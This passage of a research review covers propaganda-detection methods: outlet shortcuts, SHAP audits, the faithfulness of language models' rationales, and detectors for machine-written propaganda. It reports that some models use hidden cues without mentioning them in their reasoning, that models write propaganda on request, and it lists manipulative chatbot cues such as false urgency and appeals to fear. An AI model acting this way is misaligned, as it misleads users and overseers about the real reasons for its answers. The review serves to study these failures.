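| Random forest | Weighted word counts | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | Grammar, vagueness, sentiment and length | – | 92.1% |
| Always answering "propaganda" | Nothing | about 76% | about 75% |

Faye and colleagues distrust the highest scores. Word counts ignore grammar and argument, so if a model can score 98.5% with them alone, the two groups of articles must differ a lot in vocabulary. In French, some of the words that differed are not manipulative. The propaganda sites more often wrote "Kiev" and the newspapers "Kyiv". The newspapers also used more weekday names and more often contained the word "lire" (read), which probably came from links to other articles. The researchers add that the models learned from articles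 on a single topic and might do worse on propaganda about anything else.

The features in the XGBoost model look more relevant but have a similar problem. According to SHAP, the number of punctuation marks had more influence than any other grammatical feature. The propaganda articles had fewer quotation marks for their length, which might mean they quoted fewer people, but they also had fewer commas, which could be house style. The model also uses total counts for each article, and the propaganda articles were shorter, so a low count may partly indicate a short text.

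A detector could also have learned real differences between propaganda and other articles. Six annotators, including the experiment's designers, read 95 of the French articles without the web addresses. They judged the propaganda articles more exaggerated, more pejorative and less well sourced. Testing on a random split cannot show whether a detector relies on these qualities or on the spelling of Kyiv.

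### Why a detector learns the outlet

If all the articles from an outlet have the same label, a rule that recognises the outlet can classify them as accurately as a rule that recognises manipulation. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) makes this argument about a popular fake-news corpus. The corpus's 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher has articles with both labels, so both rules fit the data, and the model learns whichever is easier.

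Removing the obvious clues does not solve this, because the publishers' habits affect too much of the vocabulary for any list of deleted words to remove them. The tag "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.2% of the real articles, so Verma deleted the agency's name, along with thousands of duplicate articles. Logistic regression on word counts still reached an F1 of 98.1 (F1 scores in this section are out of 100). Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights only lowered it to 92.6. The strongest signs of real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, and the strongest signs of fake news included "video" and "getty images".

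### New outlets and new topics

A better test keeps some outlets out of the training data. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, did this with NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Each article has the reliability label of its source, so the models learn to detect unreliable outlets, a task related to propaganda detection but not the same. The researchers split one sample at random and another so that no outlet appeared in both the training and test sets. Both classes were the same size, so giving every article the same label would be 50% accurate.

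| Detector | Random split | New outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words and short phrases | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |

Both models learned something that carries over to new outlets, but DistilBERT's lead shrank from 7.6 points in the random split to 0.9 on those outlets. It missed 9% of the unreliable articles in the random split and 35% of those from new outlets. Someone who chose DistilBERT for its random-split results would give up readable weights for an advantage that mostly disappears when the model is used on new outlets.

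In Verma's experiment, the neural network, DistilBERT, did clearly worse than the word-count models. The models were trained on some subjects, mainly politics, and tested on others, such as world news. Verma compared them by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones across all thresholds. It fell from 99.95 to 94.8 for the best linear model and from 100 to 87.1 for DistilBERT. At its normal threshold, DistilBERT labeled almost everything fake and had an F1 of 26, while labeling every article fake would give 21. Its F1 on validation data from the training subjects was 99.95, so a developer would have had no warning. DistilBERT had a lower average precision than the linear model in all five runs with different random seeds.

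Reuters supplied all the real news in this test too, so the linear model may have done well by recognising Reuters. Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a set of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated individually. All the models ranked the statements only slightly better than chance, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". But the statements average 18 words, while the training articles average about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

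The readable models in both studies use word counts, which can include the names of outlets. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, instead tested stylistic features such as sentence complexity, parts of speech and sentiment. They trained on articles labelled according to their outlet and tested on articles that a fact-checking organisation had labelled individually. The stylistic features generalised better than word-based methods, including BERT, and better than the language model LLaMA. This is the most direct evidence here that named features can help a detector on unfamiliar news, although LLaMA is no longer a strong language model.

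Hoy and Koulouri improved their results further by counting advertisements, external links and social media share buttons. Many fake-news sites exist to earn advertising money, so these counts may well be useful. But they would be a poor reason to call an article manipulative, because a site can publish an honest report surrounded by advertisements.

Text alone may sometimes not contain enough information to classify an outlet. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) compares ways to classify whole websites. A neural network that used only text found 39 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test set, while a model that also used sharing patterns found 101. The text model was limited to the first 512 tokens of each site's combined articles, so a model that used more text might narrow the gap.

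### Can SHAP reveal the shortcut?

A logistic regression with readable features can still learn to rely on outlet names, but an auditor can easily find this by looking at its weights. In the model that Bašić and colleagues trained on the random split, "tass", the name of a Russian news agency, had the third-largest weight out of 30,000. "Ap" was seventh and "natural news", the name of a website, was ninth.

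The researchers then used the same model to check SHAP. They calculated SHAP contributions for every article, averaged their absolute values for each word or phrase, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by weight. Only about 35% to 40% of the top 50 features matched. "Tass" dropped to 30th place in the SHAP ranking, and the other outlet names fell out of the top 50. Many common words entered it, including "the", which was 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

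However, the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, a word's contribution is

w(x − x̄)

where w is its weight, x is its value in the article and x̄ is its average value. Suppose x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be the share of articles that contain it. Then x̄ = p. The contribution has size |w|(1 − p) in a share p of the articles and |w|p in the rest, so its average size is 2p(1 − p)|w|.

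| Word | Weight | Share of articles | Average contribution | Contribution when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | 2.0 | 1% | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| Common word | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The common word ranks higher on average, even though the outlet name matters far more in the articles that contain it. The SHAP explanation of any such article would show the name's larger contribution. The comparison therefore shows that averaging can hide a shortcut, but it does not prove that SHAP's explanations of the model were wrong. An auditor should also look at the largest contributions in single articles, especially those of rare words.

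Bašić and colleagues also noticed that SHAP sometimes gave the same word as the main reason for labeling one article "reliable" and another "unreliable". They call this impossible for logistic regression, but the formula allows it because x − x̄ is positive when the word is present and negative when it is absent.

### Adding genre, topic and persuasion techniques

If detectors learn the vocabulary of particular outlets, giving them information about persuasion might make them depend on it less. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, test this idea on the English part of the Ukraine corpus, which has 3,219 propaganda articles and 1,004 reliable ones. Their hybrid model represents each article by 335 numbers:

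- 300 numbers from fastText, a method that represents words as embeddings without considering their context
- 3 numbers for the genre (reporting, opinion or satire)
- 9 numbers for the topic
- 23 counts, one for each of 23 persuasion techniques

A small neural network turns these into a propaganda score. The researchers compare it with a "lite" version, which groups the techniques into six categories, and a version that uses only the 300 text numbers.

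The experiments use four splits of the data. The first split is random. In the second, called "sources", the test outlets do not appear in training. In the third, the mainstream outlets in training lean left and those in the test lean right. In the fourth, the mainstream outlets in training have high credibility ratings, and those held back for validation and testing, such as the Daily Mail, have lower ones. The last two splits distribute the propaganda at random, so only the mainstream outlets are new.

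Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then F1. The last column is a calculation from the published scores.

| Split | Hybrid | Hybrid lite | Text only | Always "propaganda" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.08 / 87.50 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.55 |
| Sources | 79.45 / 88.37 | 34.24 / 31.42 | 20.54 / 0 | 79.45 / 88.55 |
| Political leaning | 69.86 / 81.66 | 67.12 / 79.66 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.55 |
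| Credibility | 79.45 / 86.95 | 56.16 / 69.81 | 20.54 / 0 | 79.45 / 88.55 |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is the most robust model. It has the highest average F1, 86.12, and the smallest variance between splits. The text-only model is slightly better on the random split and clearly better on the political one, but its performance drops sharply on the other two.

### The hybrid does not beat a constant answer

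The text-only model has only two different pairs of accuracy and F1 scores across the splits. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, always answering "propaganda" gives an accuracy of 79.45% and an F1 of 2 × 0.7945/1.7945, or about 88.5%, while always answering "reliable" gives an accuracy of about 20.5% and an F1 of 0. The text-only scores match these apart from rounding, so the model gave every article in a test set the same answer, including on the two splits where it appears to beat the hybrid.

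The always-yes rule would also match the hybrid's accuracy on two splits and exceed it on the other two, and its F1 would be higher on all four. Its average F1 is about 88.5, with zero variance. By Faye and colleagues' measure of robustness, it would be the most robust detector, even though it ignores the article.

The published scores also show how many articles of each kind the hybrid classified correctly. The scores are all consistent with a test set of 58 propaganda articles and 15 reliable ones. On the credibility split, for example, an accuracy of 79.45% means that the hybrid classified 58 of the 73 articles correctly and made 15 errors. F1 equals 2c/(2c + errors), where c is the number of propaganda articles that the model flags. An F1 of 86.95 therefore gives c = 50, so the other 8 correctly classified articles were reliable ones.

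| Split | Propaganda flagged, of 58 | Reliable articles recognised, of 15 | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Sources | 57 | 1 | 52.5% |
| Political leaning | 49 | 2 | 48.9% |
| Credibility | 50 | 8 | 69.8% |

Any rule that ignores the text averages 50% in the last column. The hybrid scores about the same on the first three splits, where it labels nearly every reliable article as propaganda. It separates the two classes only on the credibility split. The difference there is probably too large to be chance, although it is based on 15 reliable articles.

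The number 73 is an inference, and it is surprisingly small, since a tenth of the English corpus would be about 420 articles. Faye and colleagues also say they report averages over five runs, which would not usually correspond so closely to whole numbers of articles. If the test sets were larger, the percentages in the last column would still follow from the published scores.

The result on the random split suggests that something went wrong in training. In 2024, Faye and colleagues scored 98.5% on the same English corpus using only word counts, so the articles are easy to tell apart when the training and test sets share outlets. The text-only model gives the same answer for every article even on the random split, so it has learned nothing useful. Its failure on new sources is therefore not evidence that text embeddings generalise badly or that adding persuasion techniques would fix the problem.

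The rule for ending training may be partly responsible. Training stopped when the F1 on validation data had not improved for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the best version. When most articles are propaganda, a network that starts by flagging everything has a high F1. If its F1 has to fall before it improves, this rule can stop training too early and restore the version that flags everything. Choosing the version with the best average accuracy over the two classes would avoid rewarding a network for giving every article the same label.

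### Used by the model, but useful?

Faye and colleagues also used SHAP to measure which inputs influenced the hybrid. They summed the contributions within each group of inputs, took the absolute value, and averaged it over the articles. The text embeddings had the most influence on the random split. The persuasion techniques had comparatively more influence on the credibility split, and the results on the other two splits were mixed. The researchers take this as confirmation that the added features help the model generalise to new sources.

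SHAP cannot confirm that, because it explains the model's score whether or not the score is right. Suppose the model flags articles that score above 0.5, and the technique counts raise one article's score from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's from 0.6 to 0.7. The counts contribute 0.3 and 0.1, but the model would have flagged both articles without them. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the effect, so a model that mistakenly treated loaded language as a sign of reliable news could have the same average as one that used it correctly.

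On the sources split, the hybrid used the technique counts but recognised only one of the 15 reliable articles. The explanation "this model uses persuasion techniques" can therefore be true of a detector that hardly distinguishes propaganda from news. On the credibility split, the techniques may have helped, since they had the most influence there and the model did better than chance. To test this, the researchers would need to remove only the techniques, keep genre and topic, and compare the two models' accuracy on each class. Their published comparisons either merge the techniques into broader categories or remove all the added features at once.

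The counts are also unreliable. Faye and colleagues obtained them from GATE Cloud, an online service that uses trained neural networks to label texts. Its *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier* is based on a system that Wu, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) describe in *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*. That system came second in a competition to detect the 23 techniques in English, but its F1 over all the labels together was only 36.8. The team's average F1 over the three genre classes was 61.3 in English. One version of the technique classifier labels whole documents and ignores everything after roughly the first 256 words. Faye and colleagues may have used another version, which marks individual passages, since they count techniques.

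Even if the hybrid did rely on loaded language to flag an article, a reader would have to check the passages counted as loaded, because the classifier that counts them often makes mistakes. Those mistakes could also vary with an outlet's style, as the leaky scores in a concept bottleneck can.

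## Language models that explain their own verdicts on propaganda

A language model can label an article as propaganda and give its reasons in the same answer. Its rationale can describe how a passage influences a reader, which a list of word scores cannot do. But the model writes this rationale by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so it can describe the article well without accurately describing how the model reached its verdict.

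### Reasons before or after the verdict

Some models give a verdict on an article first, then write a rationale with both the article and the verdict as input. That rationale cannot have influenced the verdict, because it did not exist yet. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes the rationale before choosing a verdict, so the rationale becomes part of the input and can influence the verdict.

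A rationale written before the verdict may still have no influence on it. Suppose a model gives an article a 90% probability of being propaganda whether its rationale is about loaded language, missing sources or the weather. P(y | x, r), the probability of verdict y given article x and rationale r, is then the same for every r, so the rationale does not explain the verdict. Writing the rationale first makes it possible for the rationale to be faithful, but only a test can show whether the model uses it.

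### A pool of worked examples

Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, argue that people should trust an explanation only if the detection depends on it. Their system, ReCoT, has a language model reason about a propaganda technique before it marks the passages that use it. The model's weights never change. ReCoT instead improves a pool of worked examples:

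1. For every training article, the language model Mistral Small 3.2 writes its reasoning and marks passages, and software compares these with the passages that human annotators marked.
2. For each article in turn, the software picks reasoning about other articles, usually two pieces, and the model tries again with these as examples.
3. If the new attempt matches the annotators better, it replaces the old one and becomes more likely to serve as an example later.
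4. After 25 rounds, the model receives one to five examples from the pool with each new article, then reasons and marks passages.

The comparison in steps 1 and 3 gives partial credit. If the annotators marked ten words and the model marks five of them and no others, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. An all-or-nothing score would reject most of the small improvements in early rounds.

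The researchers used 1,266 English-language news articles about two controversies in India, a citizenship law and the farmers' protests, for training and testing. Nine annotators marked 3,922 passages with techniques from a list of 20. On 20 articles chosen to include ambiguous cases, the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 0.63. The researchers also tested ReCoT on the PTC, an older corpus of English news. The table gives the F1 averaged over techniques. Reprompting and GEPA are earlier methods that automatically improve a model's instructions or examples.

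| Method | Model | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mistral | 0.412 | 0.235 |
| No examples | Mistral | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| No examples, reasoning first | Mistral | 0.285 | 0.186 |
| One example | Mistral | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| Reprompting | Mistral | 0.326 | 0.160 |
| GEPA | Mistral | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| ReCoT, three examples | Mistral | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| ReCoT, four examples | Qwen | 0.326 | 0.200 |

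On the Indian articles, ReCoT does better than every method except fine-tuning. Its score of 0.364 slightly overstates its performance because it is the highest of 15 combinations of settings with Mistral, but the average of the 15 is about 0.34, and 11 of them beat Reprompting. On the PTC, ReCoT's best score only equals Mistral's score with one ordinary example, and ReCoT with Mistral and three examples does worse than Mistral with no examples.

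Afroz and colleagues suggest that this is because the PTC covers many unrelated events, so the examples are often about a different topic from the article. But scores on the PTC rose to between 0.185 and 0.224 when they used examples from the Indian news pool, although examples about Indian protests should match PTC articles even less. The pool built from the PTC may contain worse examples.

The researchers emphasise that ReCoT reaches 88% of the fine-tuned model's score on Indian news and 85% on the PTC. But on the Indian articles, ReCoT beats the fine-tuned model on the overlap measure that Da San Martino and colleagues introduced with the PTC, so that model is not the upper bound the researchers call it. On this measure, ReCoT scores 0.277, a prompt with one ordinary example scores 0.244, and the fine-tuned model scores 0.210.

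### Better reasoning, or better-looking reasoning?

Eleven lay readers and nine experts rated 20 pieces of ReCoT's reasoning from before the first round and after the last, without knowing which was which. Among lay readers, the share of "good" ratings rose from 15% to 67% for clarity and from 21% to 85% for relevance to the article. The experts, who had also annotated the articles, judged whether the reasoning stuck to one technique and applied its definition correctly. Their share of "good" ratings rose from 0% to 83%.

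These ratings measure plausibility. They also describe reasoning from the training pool, and the software selected that reasoning by checking the marked passages against the correct ones, so reasoning about new articles may look worse. The selection would raise scores in the pool even if the examples did nothing, because the model's answers vary randomly between attempts and the software kept the best of 26.

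Afroz and colleagues did not test faithfulness. ReCoT keeps whichever attempt marks better passages, so irrelevant reasoning would be kept if the passages happened to be good. A direct test would replace the model's reasoning, just before it marks the passages, with reasoning that reaches the opposite conclusion. If the model still marked the same passages, it would not be using the reasoning.

In one error they describe, the model marked "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a text where the annotators had found no propaganda. The researchers attribute this false alarm to the legal terms. A rationale for it might cite an attack on someone's reputation when the model had only reacted to a strong word. The model also missed a sentence calling a promise of citizenship "just a lollipop and a show-off".

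### Explanations written from the correct answer

Training a model to explain propaganda requires examples of explanations. Hasanain and colleagues published what they describe as the first such dataset in 2025, with about 21,000 Arabic texts and 6,000 English ones. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 47,734 texts and added labels for 23 techniques and the passages that use them. OpenAI's o1 model wrote ProBel's explanations after receiving the correct label, the techniques and the marked passages, following the procedure of the 2025 dataset.

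For that dataset, three people rated every explanation in the test sets for faithfulness, clarity, plausibility and informativeness, and their ratings agreed closely. But o1 was given the verdict, so there was no decision process for its explanation to describe. "Faithfulness" here can only mean that the explanation fits the text and its label. A detector trained on these examples learns to write what o1 would write when given the right answer, and its explanations will presumably sound just as confident when its verdict is wrong.

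Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model, to label texts and explain the labels. They scored its explanations by how similar their embeddings were to those of o1's explanations, and got 0.66 in Arabic and 0.72 in English. Pairing each of o1's explanations with a random one from the same language already gives 0.58 and 0.63, so the model's scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers note that such scores do not assess whether an explanation reflects the model's own decision process, and leave that to future work.

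The researchers also trained Qwen on reasoning that GPT-5 had written after being given the correct answers. At judging whether a text was propaganda, this version had a macro-F1 of 0.727 in Arabic and 0.668 in English, lower than the 0.763 and 0.735 of the version trained without the reasoning. Asking a model to reason before answering, without training it, had mixed effects. In Arabic, it raised GPT-5's macro-F1 from 0.595 to 0.646 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.553 to 0.505. In English, neither model's score changed much.

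### Good on loaded language, poor on nearly everything else

A rationale that names the wrong technique misleads readers, regardless of how the model produced it. The next table shows how well the systems in *ProBel* performed. The scores for techniques are micro-F1, which pools all the labels and so gives common techniques the most weight.

| System | Propaganda or not, Arabic | Propaganda or not, English | Techniques, Arabic | Techniques, English |
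|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 0.380 | 0.419 | 0.466 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5, reasoning first | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.358 | 0.252 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning first | 0.505 | 0.673 | 0.218 | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5, trained to label and explain | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.575 | 0.272 |
| Qwen 2.5, trained only to label | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.581 | 0.353 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest models, are worse at naming propaganda techniques in Arabic than a baseline that labels every text "loaded language". Training helps a lot in Arabic. In English, the model that also explains its verdicts is clearly worse at naming techniques than the one that only labels, though the label-only model had the advantage of separate training for each task and language.

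The results differ widely between techniques, which the averages don't show. Here are the explaining model's F1 scores for five techniques, beside those of the always-yes rule.

| Technique | Arabic | Always-yes, Arabic | English | Always-yes, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.798 | 0.675 | 0.440 | 0.199 |
| Name calling | 0.562 | 0.269 | 0.291 | 0.136 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
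| Doubt | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.020 |

Fourteen techniques occur fewer than 20 times in the Arabic test set, and the model scores zero on 11 of them. In English, 11 techniques are that rare, and it scores zero on 10. These are too few cases to show much about any one technique. But the model also does poorly on causal oversimplification, which has 58 cases in Arabic and 40 in English, so bad luck is unlikely to explain that result. If an article blames a recession on a single politician, for example, the model will almost never give that as its reason for calling the article propaganda.

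The shortage of labelled examples is worse in some other languages. Piskorski and colleagues trained a classifier for each of three Slavic languages on 25 techniques. The average F1 was 0.24 for Bulgarian, 0.23 for Polish and 0.07 for Russian, where the classifier scored zero on most techniques. The researchers had only about a third as many labelled training sentences for Russian, but the Russian texts were also social media posts, while the others were parliamentary debates. Within the debates, the Polish classifier scored 0.61 on appeals to values, with 176 training sentences, and the Bulgarian one scored zero, with 41.

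Labels from another language do not always make up for missing labels in the target language. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen only on English, its technique score in Arabic fell from 0.238 to 0.047. But training only on Arabic raised its English score from 0.125 to 0.272, as high as training on both languages did.

Classifiers of this quality are already in use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin for fact-checkers, which has more than 140,000 users. The plugin's persuasion classifier highlights sentences and names the techniques in them. Across 23 techniques and nine languages, the classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.237 and a micro-F1 of 0.418. Users can raise the confidence needed for a label to appear, which should remove some wrong labels but also miss more techniques.

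### Changing the evidence

One test of faithfulness, a variant of erasure, is to change the evidence cited in the rationale and run the model again. Suppose a model gives an article a 90% probability of being propaganda and gives as its reason that the article calls refugees "vermin". If replacing "vermin" with "people" lowers the probability to 30%, the word clearly mattered. If the probability only falls to 88%, the rationale looks unfaithful.

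The explanation may still be faithful, because the article might contain a second insult that is enough for the same verdict without the first. Removing both would settle that. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises more general objections to this kind of test. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed verdict proves little. Tiny edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text. Some models still predict a review's sentiment after the researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

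Repeating the test and adding harmless control edits can deal with the first two problems. If replacing "vermin" changes the verdict in 18 of 20 runs and replacing an unimportant word changes it in 2 of 20, randomness is a poor explanation. The last objection seems weaker, because the test is meant to find verdicts that survive without the cited evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say such a result can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

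### Planting a hint

The other method adds information that should not affect the verdict and checks whether the rationale mentions it. A tester could submit the same article once with no source and once under the name of a notorious propaganda site. If the name changes the verdict, a faithful rationale should mention it. Suppose the name changes the verdict on 30 articles out of 100 and the rationale mentions it in 6 of those 30. The disclosure rate is then 20%. The other 70 articles are excluded because the name did not change their verdicts.

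*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises earlier experiments of this kind, in which language models often used hidden cues to answer but left them out of their reasoning. Newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

Tapwal and colleagues ran a related test on language models that judge summaries. Each model compared a summary written by a language model with one from older software. The texts stayed the same, but the labels saying which was which were absent, correct or swapped, or the researchers replaced them with a meaningless badge. They measured how far the labels moved the rankings, and also how much the explanation changed when the ranking stayed the same. For two explanations, the change is

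δ = (1 − cos θ)/2

where θ is the angle between their embeddings, so 0 means they are identical in meaning as far as the embedding can tell. This catches a problem that a hint test alone would miss, in which a label has no effect on the verdict but changes the reasons given for it. The researchers report substantial effects of the labels and badges.

Their remedy is to have the model first write notes on each summary, with quotations, and then score the summaries from these notes alone, without editing them. This made rankings and explanations markedly more stable when the labels changed. For propaganda, the same procedure would tie the verdict to the notes more firmly than ReCoT does, provided the scoring step has no access to the article. The notes could still be unfair, because a model that can identify an article as coming from a propaganda site might quote only its worst sentences.

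### Accurate verdicts with less faithful reasons

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tested multimodal language models' rationales about whether an image supports a message, such as a picture of a kitchen for "Make coffee at home". The models tended to treat any relevant object as proof that the image was persuasive. One called the kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although most people who rated the image disagreed. Reasoning before answering lowered balanced accuracy in three of four small models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

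The researchers then trained the models on rationales from larger ones, which covered both whole scenes and details, and sometimes included evidence against the verdict. They measured three properties of the resulting rationales:

- **Groundedness:** whether the image contains what the rationale describes.
- **Consistency:** whether the verdict follows from the rationale.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the model becomes less confident when software edits the image to weaken the cited evidence.

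For sensitivity, they calculated

Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

where ŷ is the original verdict, m the message, I the image and I′ the edited version. Any positive value counts as sensitive. A drop in confidence from 0.80 to 0.60 gives about 0.29 and a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 gives about 0.01, and both pass, although neither would change the verdict. The researchers checked that tiny changes did not drive their results.

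Averaged over the four models, training with rationales raised balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 74.5%, about the same as training on labels without rationales (73.3%). Groundedness rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and consistency by about 9 points. Sensitivity was highest before training and fell most in LLaVA. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained models learned from the larger models' rationales to mention many details, including unimportant ones. A rationale can therefore describe the image more accurately but be a worse guide to what decided the verdict.

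Text detectors could have the same problem. The explanations in *ProBel* also come from a larger model that received the correct answer, so a detector trained on them could learn to list every suspicious phrase, even if its verdict does not depend on all of them. The percentages from the image tests, however, are weak evidence about text, because image-editing software can change more than intended, and annotators judged only 74.9% of the edits successful. In an article, a tester can replace one insult and leave the rest alone, and can check a quotation by searching for it. Some propaganda techniques are harder to edit than an object in an image, though. Whataboutism may depend on how a whole paragraph answers a charge, so deleting a single word may not remove it.

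### Plausible stories or useful arguments?

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They doubt that the explanations are faithful mainly because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and models tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate. The researchers cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

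They still argue for using such explanations, because people can treat them as arguments. A moderator can check an argument against the post, as with a technique label, without knowing what the model responded to. Several models could also generate arguments for different verdicts, and the moderator could choose between them. Another proposal is to use a language model to put the output of a more faithful method into plain words, and to check that it has not made anything up.

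But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with the advice to treat explanations as arguments. The two are consistent only if the advice is limited to judging the post at hand, because nobody can predict or correct the detector without knowing what it relies on. A developer who reads that a model flagged an article for insults might remove mislabelled insults from the training data, but this would not help if the model had actually flagged the article because it recognised the outlet.

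People who expect rationales to help users predict and correct a model can cite ReCoT, because a person could rewrite faulty reasoning in its pool of examples, which is not possible by hand with a fine-tuned network's weights. Afroz and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the model follows the reasoning in its examples. A test of whether rationales help with prediction would resemble the experiment in which users liked LIME's explanations best but then predicted the detector's output less accurately. Herrewijnen and colleagues present a position and a research agenda, with no new measurements of either benefit.

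### Readers think harder while the tool is on

In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of propaganda make people read news more critically, and how long the effect lasts. Their browser extension uses GPT-4o to highlight passages, name the technique and explain it. It can also add background information from web searches. They recruited 506 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups.

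| Group | First session | People | People a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Article 2 | 100 | 82 |
| List of 14 techniques | The list, then article 2 | 103 | 86 |
| Highlights and explanations | Article 1 with the tool, then article 2 without | 102 | 81 |
| Highlights and background | Article 1 with the tool, then article 2 without | 101 | 87 |
| Highlights, explanations and background | Article 1 with the tool, then article 2 without | 100 | 88 |

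A week later, everyone who returned read a third article without the tool. After each article, participants answered questions about how critically they had thought and judged whether particular statements were propaganda.

While they had the tool, all three groups reported more critical thinking than the group without help. The evidence is strongest for the group with both explanations and background (p < 0.001). It is weak for explanations alone (p = 0.020) and background alone (p = 0.048), given ten possible comparisons between groups. The tool's users also read a different article from everyone else, so the article could explain part of the difference. Because every version of the tool highlighted passages, the experiment cannot show how much the explanations added to the highlights.

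The effect was gone by the next article in the same session. Critical thinking fell in all three groups when they lost the tool (p < 0.001), and they no longer differed significantly from the people who had never had it. A week later there was still no consistent difference. Hoferer and colleagues suspect that people relied on the tool rather than learning from it. They also note that the tool made people interact more with the article, which could explain the temporary rise, and that paid participants may have had little reason to learn.

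People with the tool also felt more aware of propaganda but were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements, which is worrying if the explanations are often wrong. GPT-5, a later model than the one in the extension, names techniques poorly in *ProBel*, so some of the labels readers saw were probably mistaken. The experiment did not include deliberately false explanations, so it did not show whether readers were evaluating the reasons or just accepting them.

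## Detecting manipulation by AI systems

Language models can write propaganda on request, and a chatbot can adapt its arguments to what a user has just said. A detector designed for human-written news articles may fail on either.

### News detectors on machine-written articles

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had three language models write articles from the main claims of real news stories, with instructions to produce either propaganda or ordinary reporting. They then ran the articles through a RoBERTa detector they had trained on human-written news, partly from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. The detector had an F1 of 0.98 on test articles.

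| Writer | Propaganda flagged | Ordinary articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Three annotators labelled 200 of Llama's articles and nearly always agreed with the detector, so some of the supposed propaganda that it did not flag was probably not propaganda. The results also suggest that the detector learned more than the house style of particular outlets, since these articles did not come from any outlet. But the propaganda was not subtle, as Llama's articles contained an average of 24 instances of propaganda techniques each.

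To find out why the detector wrongly flagged ordinary articles, Jose and colleagues counted the techniques in them with a second set of RoBERTa classifiers, one per technique. Llama's 80 wrongly flagged articles averaged 2.6 techniques, compared with 2.2 in the articles that the detector passed (p = 0.026). For Mistral, the averages were 2.6 and 2.09 (p = 0.37). They suggest that even a few more techniques can cause the detector to flag a borderline article.

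This is weak evidence that the detector relies on techniques. The difference for Mistral is the larger of the two, and it may have missed significance only because there were fewer articles. The count alone can't decide the verdict either, because some passed articles must have at least three techniques (the average is 2.2) and some flagged articles must have two or fewer (the average is 2.6).

The technique classifiers can also mistake a report that fans called a goalkeeper "useless" for name calling, and a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake for flag-waving. Both kinds of detector were trained partly on the same corpus, so they may share such mistakes, which would make flagged articles appear to contain more techniques. An erasure test on the loaded sentences, with neutral sentences as a control, would be better evidence.

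The detector can still be useful for measuring a model's output. Jose and colleagues trained Llama further to avoid propaganda, and their most successful method reduced the share of flagged articles from 77% to 10%. Two annotators checked 50 of the new articles and found at most one that was propaganda.

### Eight cues in a chatbot's replies

For conversations, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight manipulative cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

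| Cue | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| False promises | Offers a reward that it cannot ensure and that is very unlikely |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing limited time or supply |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they have acted wrongly, or would do so by not acting |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates real dangers or invents new ones |
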